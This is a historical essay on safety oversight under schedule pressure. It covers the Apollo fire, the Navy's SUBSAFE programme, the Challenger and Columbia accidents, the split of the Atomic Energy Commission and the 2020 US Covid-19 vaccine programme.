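Another warning came in 1966, when Ronald Newswald, reviewing a book on space test chambers, predicted that the first casualty in space would probably occur on the ground. He was worried about hazards of the chambers other than fire, such as changes of pressure, so his prediction was not a forecast of the Apollo fire, though it looks like one in hindsight.

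### Dissent: complaints about delay and workmanship

General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, led the most thorough criticism of North American before the fire. His team spent two weeks at the company in late 1965 because of its "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo needed. Sub-teams covered planning, contracts, engineering, manufacturing, and reliability and quality, but none was specifically responsible for safety. The team found that hardware was late, cost estimates were unreliable and workmanship was poor. The estimated cost of one rocket stage had more than tripled. In the published text, Phillips does not mention a cabin fire.

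Phillips sent his findings to North American's president, Leland Atwood, on 19 December 1965 and asked what Atwood would do by the end of January. Atwood set up a group of senior executives to respond. Phillips's team returned in April 1966, and Phillips told Atwood that the company was moving in the right direction.

The review still has some bearing on the fire. The spacecraft that burned was on North American's production line while the team was there, and the Apollo 204 Review Board later found bad wiring, the most likely source of the spark. Better workmanship might have prevented the ignition, but it would have done nothing about the oxygen or the nylon. Phillips mainly demanded that the company catch up, and Mueller told Atwood that his only purpose was to carry out Apollo "on schedule and within planned costs".

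The astronauts made more specific requests. Donald Slayton, who supervised them, told Congress that they had asked for 45 changes to the spacecraft. North American had made 39 and deferred the other six to later spacecraft. The only major change among those six was a new hatch, which the astronauts wanted mainly to make it easier to do spacewalks and to leave the spacecraft after landing. The deferral is therefore weaker evidence of a rejected safety warning than it seems. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the Review Board, said that "none of us" had seriously considered a fire inside the spacecraft.

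The complaints of Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American in Florida, are the hardest to judge. In December 1966 he told a NASA technical writer sharing his hospital room that the company was cutting corners. Word reached Rocco Petrone, a senior launch manager, who had an investigator interview Baron. He described poor workmanship, dirty conditions, faulty installation and departures from test instructions. NASA passed the complaints to North American, whose managers arranged to meet him the next day. The company dismissed him in early January. He then gave NASA a 57-page report, and Petrone received a copy the day before the fire.

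John Hansel, the company's head of quality control in Florida, told a local reporter that Baron was one of his most conscientious inspectors and agreed that most of the faults he listed were real, but also called him too much of a perfectionist. Baron admitted filing so many negative reports that his department ran out of forms. A NASA engineer joked that if the agency had acted on all of them, it would not have reached the Moon until 2069. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* concludes that both organisations took Baron seriously, and that he correctly predicted a disaster, though not for any reason he could document.

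That is mostly fair on the substance, since Baron did not identify the danger of the cabin atmosphere. NASA also responded within days, which was much better than silence. But it left the investigation largely to the company he had accused, and the company dismissed him within about two weeks. Hansel later said Baron had broken rules that required his dismissal. Even if he had, other inspectors could reasonably have concluded that he was fired for complaining. The joke about 2069 also shows safety complaints being judged by how long they would delay the landing.

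### Was it overconfidence or the deadline?

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences blamed "overconfidence and complacency". Mercury and Gemini had flown safely with pure oxygen, and NASA had completed hundreds of hours of successful tests. Kurt Debus, the director of the Kennedy Space Center, similarly told a House committee that his staff had thought about fire ever since the first American space flight but "had no concept of the possible viciousness of this fire". The astronauts also missed the danger, though they had no reason to understate it.

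A second accident supports this explanation. Within days of the Apollo fire, two airmen died in a pure-oxygen fire in a test chamber at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas. The Air Force had made a similar mistake even though it had no Moon landing schedule to meet.

Others blamed the deadline almost immediately. Senator William Fulbright said the root cause was the "inflexible, but meaningless, goal" of landing by 1970. A *New York Times* editorial called the timetable technically senseless and highly dangerous. But Fulbright had long opposed the space programme, and neither he nor the newspaper showed how the deadline had led to the decision not to class the test as hazardous.

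The spacecraft's records provide better evidence of haste. North American delivered it in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and 623 more change orders followed. Test teams worked around the clock and took only Christmas and New Year's Day off. Managers issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure at 5.30 p.m. the day before the rehearsal. The Apollo 204 Review Board concluded that the late pages did not contribute to the accident, although they prevented staff from learning the procedure properly. After two schedule changes, however, the team was running several days ahead in early January.

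The strongest evidence against the deadline's defenders comes from James Webb, the head of NASA. In November 1967 he told the senators that the redesign included knowledge gained since the fire and knowledge already available at the time "which we could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of combustible material, though it isn't entirely clear which kind of knowledge he meant it to illustrate. But Roth had advised removing such material in 1964, so NASA could at least have acted sooner.

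Overconfidence and urgency explain different failures. Overconfidence rather than urgency explains why firefighters, doctors and the escape team were not at the pad, since having them there would hardly have delayed the launch. Replacing the combustible material would have taken months, and Webb's testimony makes it likely that the deadline was part of the reason this was not done. Urgency probably also influenced what managers looked for. Phillips's team investigated North American because it was behind schedule, and nobody ordered a comparable review of fire hazards.

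Neither the Senate committee nor the Apollo 204 Review Board was entirely neutral. The committee had supported Apollo and wanted it to continue, so it had reason to prefer an explanation that did not condemn the deadline. Six of the Board's eight members worked for NASA, and *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, records that many journalists doubted they would tell the full story. The Board worried that readers would take its findings as an indictment of the whole programme, but the findings were severe, and it published the technical evidence behind them. Members of Congress thought it had paid too little attention to management.

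NASA was much less open about management. On 27 February 1967 Senator Walter Mondale asked about the Phillips review, and one official replied, "I know of no unusual General Phillips report". In April Atwood said that his company had not received a copy of any report from Phillips. By May, after the document leaked, NASA and the company were describing the review as a major exercise. Mondale complained that they had argued over whether the document was a "report" or merely "notes", when it was called a report at least ten times in its own text. Webb apparently did not know about the document before the fire.

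The senators accepted NASA's testimony that the problems Phillips found had not caused the accident, but the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that the report proved NASA had failed to keep Congress fully informed. NASA's evasions hid serious problems from the people who approved its budget and could have told it to relax the date, though the evasions cannot explain why staff misjudged the test. At least some of those people would have accepted a later date. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy wrote in their additional views that a landing after 1970 would be no political or technical disaster, and that the goal was "more incentive than directive".

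### What NASA changed

NASA reclassified every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. It also limited how much combustible material could go in the cabin and where. The Senate committee considered these limits the most important improvement. A new hatch swung outwards and took three seconds to open. After long testing, NASA filled the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen. It kept pure oxygen at 5 psi for space, partly because a sudden loss of pressure in a mixed atmosphere could give the crew the bends. Technicians also installed firefighting equipment at the pad and a wire that workers could slide down to escape.

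NASA also changed who checked the work. It created an Office of Flight Safety, independent of the programme office, at headquarters and at its field centres. The office's staff reviewed design, manufacturing, testing and flight. At Kennedy, test conductors now had to send every change of procedure to the safety office for approval, even for tests that nobody had called hazardous. The rehearsal had been one of those tests, so it had escaped this check.

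NASA also told safety officers to report directly to the director of their centre. Those at Kennedy Space Center already did so before the fire, yet the official history found no written reports from them to Kurt Debus, the centre's director, in 1966. Direct access to the director had therefore not been enough. The new approval requirement gave the safety office a task it could not skip unnoticed.

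In NASA's authorisation act for 1968, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a body outside the programme, to advise the head of NASA on hazards and on whether safety standards were adequate. The panel could not stop a launch, and neither it nor the internal safety offices prevented the later loss of two Space Shuttles. NASA also hired Boeing to help integrate and check the programme, at a cost of $73 million in one year. Boeing's inspectors found wrongly marked pipes that might have caused a disaster. But Boeing was partly checking its own work, because it also built the first stage of the Moon rocket.

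All this delayed the first crewed flight, originally planned for February 1967. In January 1968 the senators expected it to be 17 or 18 months late. It took place on 11 October 1968, almost 20 months late. By May 1967 NASA had raised its estimate of the programme's total cost by $472 million, or about 2 per cent, largely because of the longer schedule. The senators did not criticise the delay. They said safety came before target dates, although they also said missing the date would be "regrettable".

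### Apollo 8 and the return of the race

The schedule soon came under pressure again. In August 1968 the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, was running late. In *The Shakedown Cruises*, Phillips recalled estimating that its first crewed flight would have to wait until March 1969. George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme, proposed sending Apollo 8 to the Moon in December without the lunar module.

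The plan was daring. Nobody had yet flown in an Apollo spacecraft or on the Saturn V rocket, and on the rocket's second uncrewed test, in April, it had vibrated badly and some of its engines had failed. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* points out that a crew in lunar orbit would depend on a single engine to get home. They would also lack a lunar module, the backup that saved the Apollo 13 crew two years later.

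Accounts differ on how much Soviet competition influenced the decision to send Apollo 8 round the Moon. Borman, who commanded the flight, said decades later that he had heard of intelligence reports of a Soviet attempt to send a man round the Moon by the end of 1968. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he called this "the reason for the change in our mission". In 1968 the public reasons Phillips gave for NASA were the late lunar module and Kennedy's deadline. These motives are compatible, since the flight would make use of the wait for the lunar module and might also beat the Soviet Union.

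The planners first kept the idea secret under the name "Sam's Budget Exercise". They met in Washington on 14 August, while Webb and Mueller were at a conference in Vienna, and agreed that the idea was feasible. According to NASA, Mueller was hesitant when he telephoned during the meeting, especially because no crew had flown Apollo yet. Webb let preparations continue but would not commit to a Moon flight until he knew how Apollo 7, the first crewed flight, had gone. *The Apollo 8 Decision* reports that Phillips's instructions of 19 August therefore still listed objectives in Earth orbit.

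Apollo 7 flew for 11 days in October, and its main engine fired eight times without failure. Engineers also certified the changes they had made to stop the Saturn V's vibrations. Phillips held several weeks of reviews and set out the arguments for and against the Apollo 8 flight in writing. Thomas Paine, who had become acting head of NASA after Webb left, approved the flight after a final review on 11 November. Apollo 8 launched on 21 December, orbited the Moon ten times and returned safely.

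The review mostly worked. Webb set a condition before committing himself, much as Sinclair had done with the magnetron in 1942. The condition was real, because an engine failure on Apollo 7 could have ended the plan, but it was incomplete, because Apollo 7 used a smaller rocket and could not show whether the Saturn V was safe for a crew. The people who weighed the risk were largely the managers responsible for the schedule, and the new advisory panel had no veto. The safe return does not prove that they judged the odds correctly.

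Apollo 8 was also an easier test of NASA's reforms than the launch-pad rehearsal would have been. Flying to the Moon was obviously dangerous, so managers looked for what might go wrong, whereas in January 1967 they had seen no danger in the rehearsal. Apollo 8 is therefore weak evidence about whether the new safety offices would have noticed a hazard that everyone else had missed.

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, more than five months before the deadline. The programme had absorbed a delay of almost 20 months to its first crewed flight, so the February 1967 launch date the test teams were working towards had been less essential than it seemed. But NASA had also saved time by taking the risk of flying Apollo 8, and nobody could have counted on that in advance.

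## How independent safety bodies fared in nuclear power, submarines and the Space Shuttle, 1963 to 2003

NASA created its safety offices soon after the Apollo fire. Nineteen years after the fire, another crew died in the Space Shuttle Challenger, and investigators heard many hours of testimony before they realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. A safeguard created after a disaster is hardest to maintain about that long afterwards, when many safe years have made it look unnecessary. The US Navy's submarine safety programme dates from the same decade as NASA's safety offices but kept far more of its power. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, gave its safety staff little power from the start, and Congress eventually abolished the commission.

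### SUBSAFE: keeping the water out

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew there could not reach the equipment to stop the flooding. Spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then needed compressed air to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system apparently froze and blocked the pipes.

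The Navy already had evidence that the joints were bad. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the testing did not delay the vessel. It found 14 per cent of them substandard. At that rate the whole submarine had

0.14 × 3,000 = 420

bad joints, and the inspectors had found only about 20. The condition shows the schedule limiting a safety check, although a longer inspection might still have missed the joint that failed.

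Despite the Cold War, the Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it had created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). The programme is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers draw a boundary around every structure, system and component that matters for those two purposes, and SUBSAFE's rules apply inside it.

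Inside the boundary, the Navy accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, such as a signed weld form or the record of a pressure test. Without that evidence it will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". A missing form can therefore stop a submarine from sailing even if nobody has proved the part dangerous. Any later repair inside the boundary needs new signatures. Before sea trials, auditors check a sample of the records and installed equipment. Other audits cover how the shipyards, the fleet and Navy headquarters do their work.

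Sullivan described three separate offices. The programme manager was responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority set the requirements and decided whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality assurance office ran the audits. When the programme manager presented a submarine for certification, representatives of the other two offices had to be present and agree, and any of the three could halt the process until someone resolved the problem. The Navy thus had an independent technical authority, a body that sets or waives safety requirements and does not answer to the manager responsible for the schedule. Its independence was limited, because for submarines coming out of a major overhaul, the safety office and the technical representative both belonged to the directorate whose head gave the final approval.

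### How much the loss record proves

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only one. USS Scorpion, which had never received SUBSAFE certification, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's benefit because it starts in 1915, when submarines were primitive. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost only two submarines, Cochino after a battery fire in 1949 and Stickleback after a collision in 1958. The disasters SUBSAFE is meant to prevent were therefore already rare, and better designs and training might have made them rarer without it. Sullivan was also the officer in charge of the programme's technical requirements. He said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have saved Scorpion.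 That may well be right, but five years after Thresher the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea.

The Navy's own experience is the best reason not to rely on the loss record. In 1984, with no certified submarine lost in 21 years, the Navy ordered a thorough evaluation of SUBSAFE. Audits found discrepancies, and some certified components failed. A panel of senior engineers then found an "unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. Counting sinkings could not have revealed these problems before a submarine sank. The Navy made the safety office an independent organisation in September 1985, and the loss of Challenger four months later gave the review more force.

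SUBSAFE decayed too, but it differs in that the Navy went looking for the decay before anyone died. The Navy also works to keep the memory of past losses alive. Every year staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. James Oberg, who worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center for 22 years, thought NASA's memorial ceremonies were too comfortable to give its staff what they needed. He recalled colleagues standing in silence for the 73 seconds of Challenger's flight and then wandering off, although the crew had stayed alive for another two and a half minutes as they fell.

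### The booster seals and the silent safety programme

The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster. The Shuttle broke apart, and all seven people aboard died.

The booster seals had been giving trouble for years. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first did not see that the joint's design was faulty, then left it uncorrected and finally accepted the danger as part of flying. Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, made this the standard example of the normalisation of deviance. When a booster came back with a scorched seal, engineers studied the damage and concluded that the seal still had a margin of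 safety. For the next flight, they treated some scorching as normal, so only worse damage would alarm them.

In February 1985, a review at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, predicted that a main seal in the nozzle joint would erode by at most 0.070 inches. The damage was worse on a flight that spring, when a main seal eroded by 0.171 inches and its backup by eight times the predicted maximum. Marshall placed a launch constraint on the next six flights, a formal notice that a problem was serious enough to justify not launching. The rules required Marshall to tell the managers above it, but it did not, and the Shuttle kept flying.

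Nobody at NASA plotted the trend either. Gas had damaged or leaked past the seals between segments on one of the first nine flights, and on more than half of the next sixteen, counting Challenger's last. Marshall's head of quality assurance said afterwards that the data "just jumps off the page". That is partly hindsight. Before Challenger's last launch the record was one flight in nine, followed by at least eight in fifteen. If nine such flights had fallen at random among 24, the chance of at most one among the first nine would have been

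[C(15,9) + 9 × C(15,8)] ÷ C(24,9) ≈ 0.05,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k flights from n. An analyst who saw those figures should have investigated, but they would not have settled the matter.

A safety test was probably causing much of the damage to the seals, and an investigation might have found this. Technicians checked the seals by pumping gas into the joint, and they had raised the pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that protected the seals, and hot gas came through these holes at ignition. But in 1985 Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's space flight programme, heard that the higher pressure was the solution.

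The safety staff should have caught all this. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program". At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware. Most of the safety organisations at the Kennedy Space Center reported to the supervisors who prepared the Shuttle for launch. NASA's chief engineer in Washington was responsible for overall safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

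Much of the decline came after NASA declared the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, following four test flights, and apparently concluded that routine flights needed less checking. Several safety offices lost staff or functions. In 1983 the programme stopped requiring the centres to report flight safety problems upwards, at the request of the safety director at the Johnson Space Center, who wanted to streamline the system. A crew safety panel that met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 had already lapsed by 1981, when its chairman retired. The outside advisory panel that Congress created after the Apollo fire still existed, but it had broadened its focus to general management and never seems to have examined the booster joints in detail. SUBSAFE avoided this loss of focus because its scope was narrow.

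### Was the deviance really normal?

Vaughan's account is fairly kind to NASA's managers. If they had sincerely come to see the damage as normal, they did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The commission judged them more harshly, concluding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre. It also found that NASA played down the joint problems in briefings as the problems grew more serious, which is hard to reconcile with an honest belief that nothing was wrong. Marshall's paperwork fits either view. It usually described the joint as having a working backup seal, years after NASA had officially decided that it did not. The error was still in the files five weeks after the accident, when nobody could have gained from it, so carelessness seems more likely than concealment.

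Some of Thiokol's engineers had not accepted the damage. The night before the launch, they warned that the cold could stiffen the rings and cause a disaster. Marshall's managers and Thiokol's executives overruled them in a teleconference to which nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. The commission said that NASA had reversed the normal burden of proof by requiring Thiokol to prove that it was not safe to launch. Normalisation helps to explain why the managers found the warning unconvincing, but the hierarchy and the pressure to keep flying, which Vaughan also stressed, are needed to explain why their opinion prevailed.

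The concept is also vulnerable to hindsight. Engineers routinely fly complex machines with known faults, and people call it deviance only when a fault kills someone. To be useful before an accident, the concept needs a test that engineers can apply. One possible test is whether they can explain the fault and predict its size. By 1985 the O-rings had failed that test, since the erosion was more than twice the predicted maximum.

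NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank before the Shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, and people often cite this as a second confirmation of Vaughan's theory. The foam strikes are evidence for the theory, but the chapter of the official report that draws the parallel with Challenger is not independent support, because Vaughan largely wrote it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history.

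### Columbia and the space station date

After the Challenger accident, NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months and set up a new safety office at headquarters. The commission had wanted that office to have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, but NASA withheld this, and each space flight centre kept a safety organisation that reported to the centre's director. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), three of NASA's old habits had returned by the eve of the Columbia accident: too little concern about unexpected behaviour, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure.

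The Shuttle flew 87 missions in between without losing a crew. In September 2001 a senior NASA official told Congress that the agency had cut the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The flights themselves could not have shown that. Even if one flight in 50 had been fatal, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been

0.98⁸⁷ ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six.

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had punctured the heat protection on its left wing during launch. Foam had also come off a tank in October 2002 and hit a booster, but managers did not class it as an in-flight anomaly, which they would have had to resolve before flying again. During Columbia's last flight, managers did not pursue engineers' request for pictures of the wing.

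NASA was then trying to deliver a module called Node 2 to the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The board called the date artificial and the pressure intense. Headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to it. Columbia was on a research flight and was not going to the station, but grounding the Shuttle would have delayed the station flights. The date therefore gave managers a motive to treat the foam as minor. It is harder to establish whether it changed their judgement, because they had been flying with foam damage long before anyone set the date.

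The board argued that the end of the Cold War had removed the main political reason for human space flight, so NASA could no longer get budget increases by appealing to a race with a rival. NASA kept its ambitions and looked for savings. The Shuttle's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA handed some safety oversight to contractors. The "can-do" culture of Apollo continued after Apollo-level funding had ended. Mission framing may therefore have done some of its damage after it stopped winning budget increases, through a confidence that staff had formed when money was plentiful.

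### The board's comparison with the Navy

NASA had started studying SUBSAFE before it lost Columbia. A joint team began work in August 2002, and the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) appeared in December, six weeks before the accident. In May 2003 the Navy's nuclear propulsion office gave 45 senior NASA managers a seminar on the Challenger launch decision.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* compared NASA with such organisations and found that it fell short. NASA first told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that this was not true in practice, and that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis. In the Navy, by contrast, named officials could stop a certification, and the procedure required them to be present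 at critical points.

The board's central proposal was an independent technical authority. According to Spaceflight Now's summary, this body would have complete control over specifications, requirements and any waivers to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A Shuttle manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would have to persuade engineers who gained nothing from an early launch. The board insisted on a structural change because, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, it had no confidence that the Shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone.

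The Navy was an imperfect model for NASA. It builds many similar submarines and has operated them for decades, while the Shuttle was still in effect an experimental vehicle. Flooding is also an obvious danger to a submarine, whereas NASA's engineers had mostly thought of falling foam as a maintenance problem. A SUBSAFE for the Shuttle would have protected Columbia only if its engineers had treated foam as a threat to the wing. But it would at least have required someone with no stake in the launch date to sign for the assumption that foam was a maintenance problem.

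### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The conflict of interest at the AEC extended to the whole agency. In 1954, Congress gave it the job of both promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the hurry to develop nuclear power mainly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and little to any shortage of electricity. In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries in need of electricity would side with the Soviet Union if it won.

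The effect on safety review was visible by 1956. A group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that there was not enough information to show it could run there without endangering the public. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, then let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although his agency was still considering the permit. The AEC refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan and approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray, who had talked of the race, voting against. Commissioner Harold Vance explained that waiting for assurance "might delay a very important program".

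The permit was conditional, and the company still had to answer the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but no one was harmed. The advisers had not predicted that fault, so the accident doesn't prove them right about this reactor, but it does show that much was still unknown. The way the advisers had been treated led Congress in 1957 to give their committee a legal basis and require the AEC to publish the committee's reports.

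Promotion also limited what the regulators could find out. In the late 1960s the AEC took money from safety research on ordinary reactors and spent it on breeders. Some small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 then suggested that emergency cooling might fail, because about 90 per cent of the water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test model differed greatly from a real reactor, but the AEC tried to keep the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Its regulators were overwhelmed as well. Their workload rose about sevenfold between 1965 and 1970 and their numbers by half, so each had

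7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.7

times as much to do.

In 1974 Congress divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an agency for energy research. In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The division received 14 per cent of the AEC's spending on regulating and developing civilian reactors that year, up from 4 per cent in 1969. The committee insisted that the new regulator have its own research staff, so that it would not depend on promoters of nuclear power for evidence. Safety was only part of the motive. Supporters of nuclear power also wanted the split, as the NRC notes in its own history. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon hoped that a separate agency would license reactors faster.

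The split gave safety regulators the final word over anyone with a development programme to protect. It changed their habits much less, because nearly all of them came from the AEC. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island saw evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but even after the split nobody had put the reports together, just as nobody at NASA later plotted the O-ring damage. After the accident the NRC set up an office to study operating data and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant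 site.

Some critics think that separation created the opposite bias. Devanney argues in *TMI Lessons* that the reorganisation left the NRC with no incentive to weigh cheap, clean electricity against a tolerable risk. Any regulator with a single duty has this drawback, but the AEC's record shows the problems with combining regulation and promotion. Wellock and Boyle (2025) record in *Atomic Fission* that the NRC survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

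### Which safeguards lasted

Three institutions are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, but some of the differences between them are large. The evidence is strongest for fixed criteria. SUBSAFE's criterion was fixed in the sense that a programme manager could not relax a requirement for one submarine to meet a date, although the Navy changed the criterion itself 37 times in its first 11 years. NASA, by contrast, accepted more O-ring damage as the damage increased.

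The power to stop work mattered nearly as much, as long as particular people held it at a particular step. Any of three Navy offices could block a certification. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after Three Mile Island and did not grant another full-power licence until August 1980. At NASA, everyone supposedly had the power to stop work, but in practice nobody did. The AEC's advisers could only make recommendations.

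Separate reporting lines seem necessary but not sufficient. NASA's safety staff at Marshall and Kennedy worked for the people they were checking, and they stayed silent. But Kennedy's safety officers had reported directly to the centre's director before the Apollo fire, and that had not helped.

The main evidence for separate funding is that, without it, the AEC took money from its safety research and NASA cut its safety offices. SUBSAFE is weaker evidence, because Sullivan described its separate powers in detail but no separate budget. Those powers also did not protect it from staff cuts. He told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and that with continued downsizing he worried whether it could still oversee its submarines properly.

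## The American Covid-19 vaccine programme, 2020

In 2020 the United States ran a crash programme whose product needed permission from an established regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense were to help companies produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. According to BioCentury, sceptics pointed out that nobody had ever taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* calls the programme "Manhattan Project Style", but it could be framed as urgent without a foreign rival, because people were dying every day and delay would mean more deaths.

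Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, led the scientific side. In an interview on the site 1619 Education, he recalled that before taking the job, he first asked whether anyone would interfere.

### Risk tolerance: what the programme compressed

Companies normally test a vaccine in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, phase 2 involves up to several hundred people, and phase 3 measures protection and side effects in thousands. Because most candidates fail, companies usually wait for one phase to finish before paying for the next.

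Auditors working for Congress found in GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that the programme's vaccine companies overlapped these steps. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1. At least half had begun injecting volunteers before finishing certain animal studies, relying partly on results from older vaccines that used the same technology. One company reviewed data for three weeks before moving to phase 3, a review that might normally take it six months.

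The companies also manufactured doses while the trials were still running. The government committed more than $18 billion to development and advance purchases, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, and would have had to throw the doses away if a vaccine failed. Early manufacturing risked public money rather than patients' health, and it let the FDA take its time without holding up production. But having doses ready also puts pressure on a regulator to authorize them, much as fitting magnetrons to two British squadrons in 1942 made it harder to forbid them to fly.

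Some of the shortcuts did affect people. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it might give people more vaccine than they needed. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led panel of the House of Representatives, found that the manufacturing contractor Emergent BioSolutions had ruined tens of millions of doses.

The programme did not shrink the final trials. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech enrolled 43,538 people, Moderna enrolled about 30,000, and Johnson & Johnson planned for 60,000. Every company still collected safety data from a small group first, and the FDA still had to decide whether each vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks.

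### Safety review: two trials stop

Each large trial also had a data and safety monitoring board, a panel of outside experts who can see during the trial which volunteers received the vaccine. A board can recommend stopping the trial, and the FDA can order a halt. *The Essential Role of Data and Safety Monitoring Boards* recommends that board members be independent of the company and that companies be ready to act on their advice.

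In early September AstraZeneca stopped its trials worldwide after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. Britain and Brazil allowed their trials to resume on 12 September, but the American trial, on hold since 6 September, did not restart until late October. Zimmer, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported that regulators had found no evidence that the vaccine directly caused the illnesses of two participants. The Independent's *Two US companies restart coronavirus vaccine trials following safety delays* reported that regulators could not rule it out either, and that the FDA advised the company to tell volunteers about symptoms such as numbness. Johnson & Johnson paused its own trial on 12 October after a volunteer fell ill, and kept it on hold for 11 days.

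Two illnesses among thousands of volunteers can easily be a coincidence, and the FDA's caution delayed AstraZeneca by more than six weeks while it was competing with other companies. By the end of January 2021 the company still had no American authorisation, though the hold may not have been the only reason. Unlike NASA's employees before the Columbia accident, the people with the power to stop these trials used it, within weeks of a presidential election.

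### Dissent: the dispute over two months of follow-up

The companies planned to apply for emergency use authorisation, which lets people use an unapproved product in a declared emergency. The law requires the FDA to find only that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The agency wanted stronger evidence for a vaccine that millions of healthy people would take. In the summer of 2020 it told companies to follow their phase 3 volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose.

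Two of its senior vaccine reviewers, Krause and Gruber (2020), explained the figure in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that harmful reactions plausibly linked to vaccination generally begin within six weeks, so two months would leave time to notice and assess them. It would also give a first indication of whether protection was fading. In a trial of 44,000 people with two equal groups, the rule meant following about 11,000 vaccinated people for at least two months.

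The rule also made authorisation before the election on 3 November almost impossible. Pfizer gave its second dose three weeks after the first, so a volunteer needed about

21 + 60 = 81 days

to complete the follow-up. Half of the volunteers would have had to enrol by 14 August, less than three weeks after the trial began.

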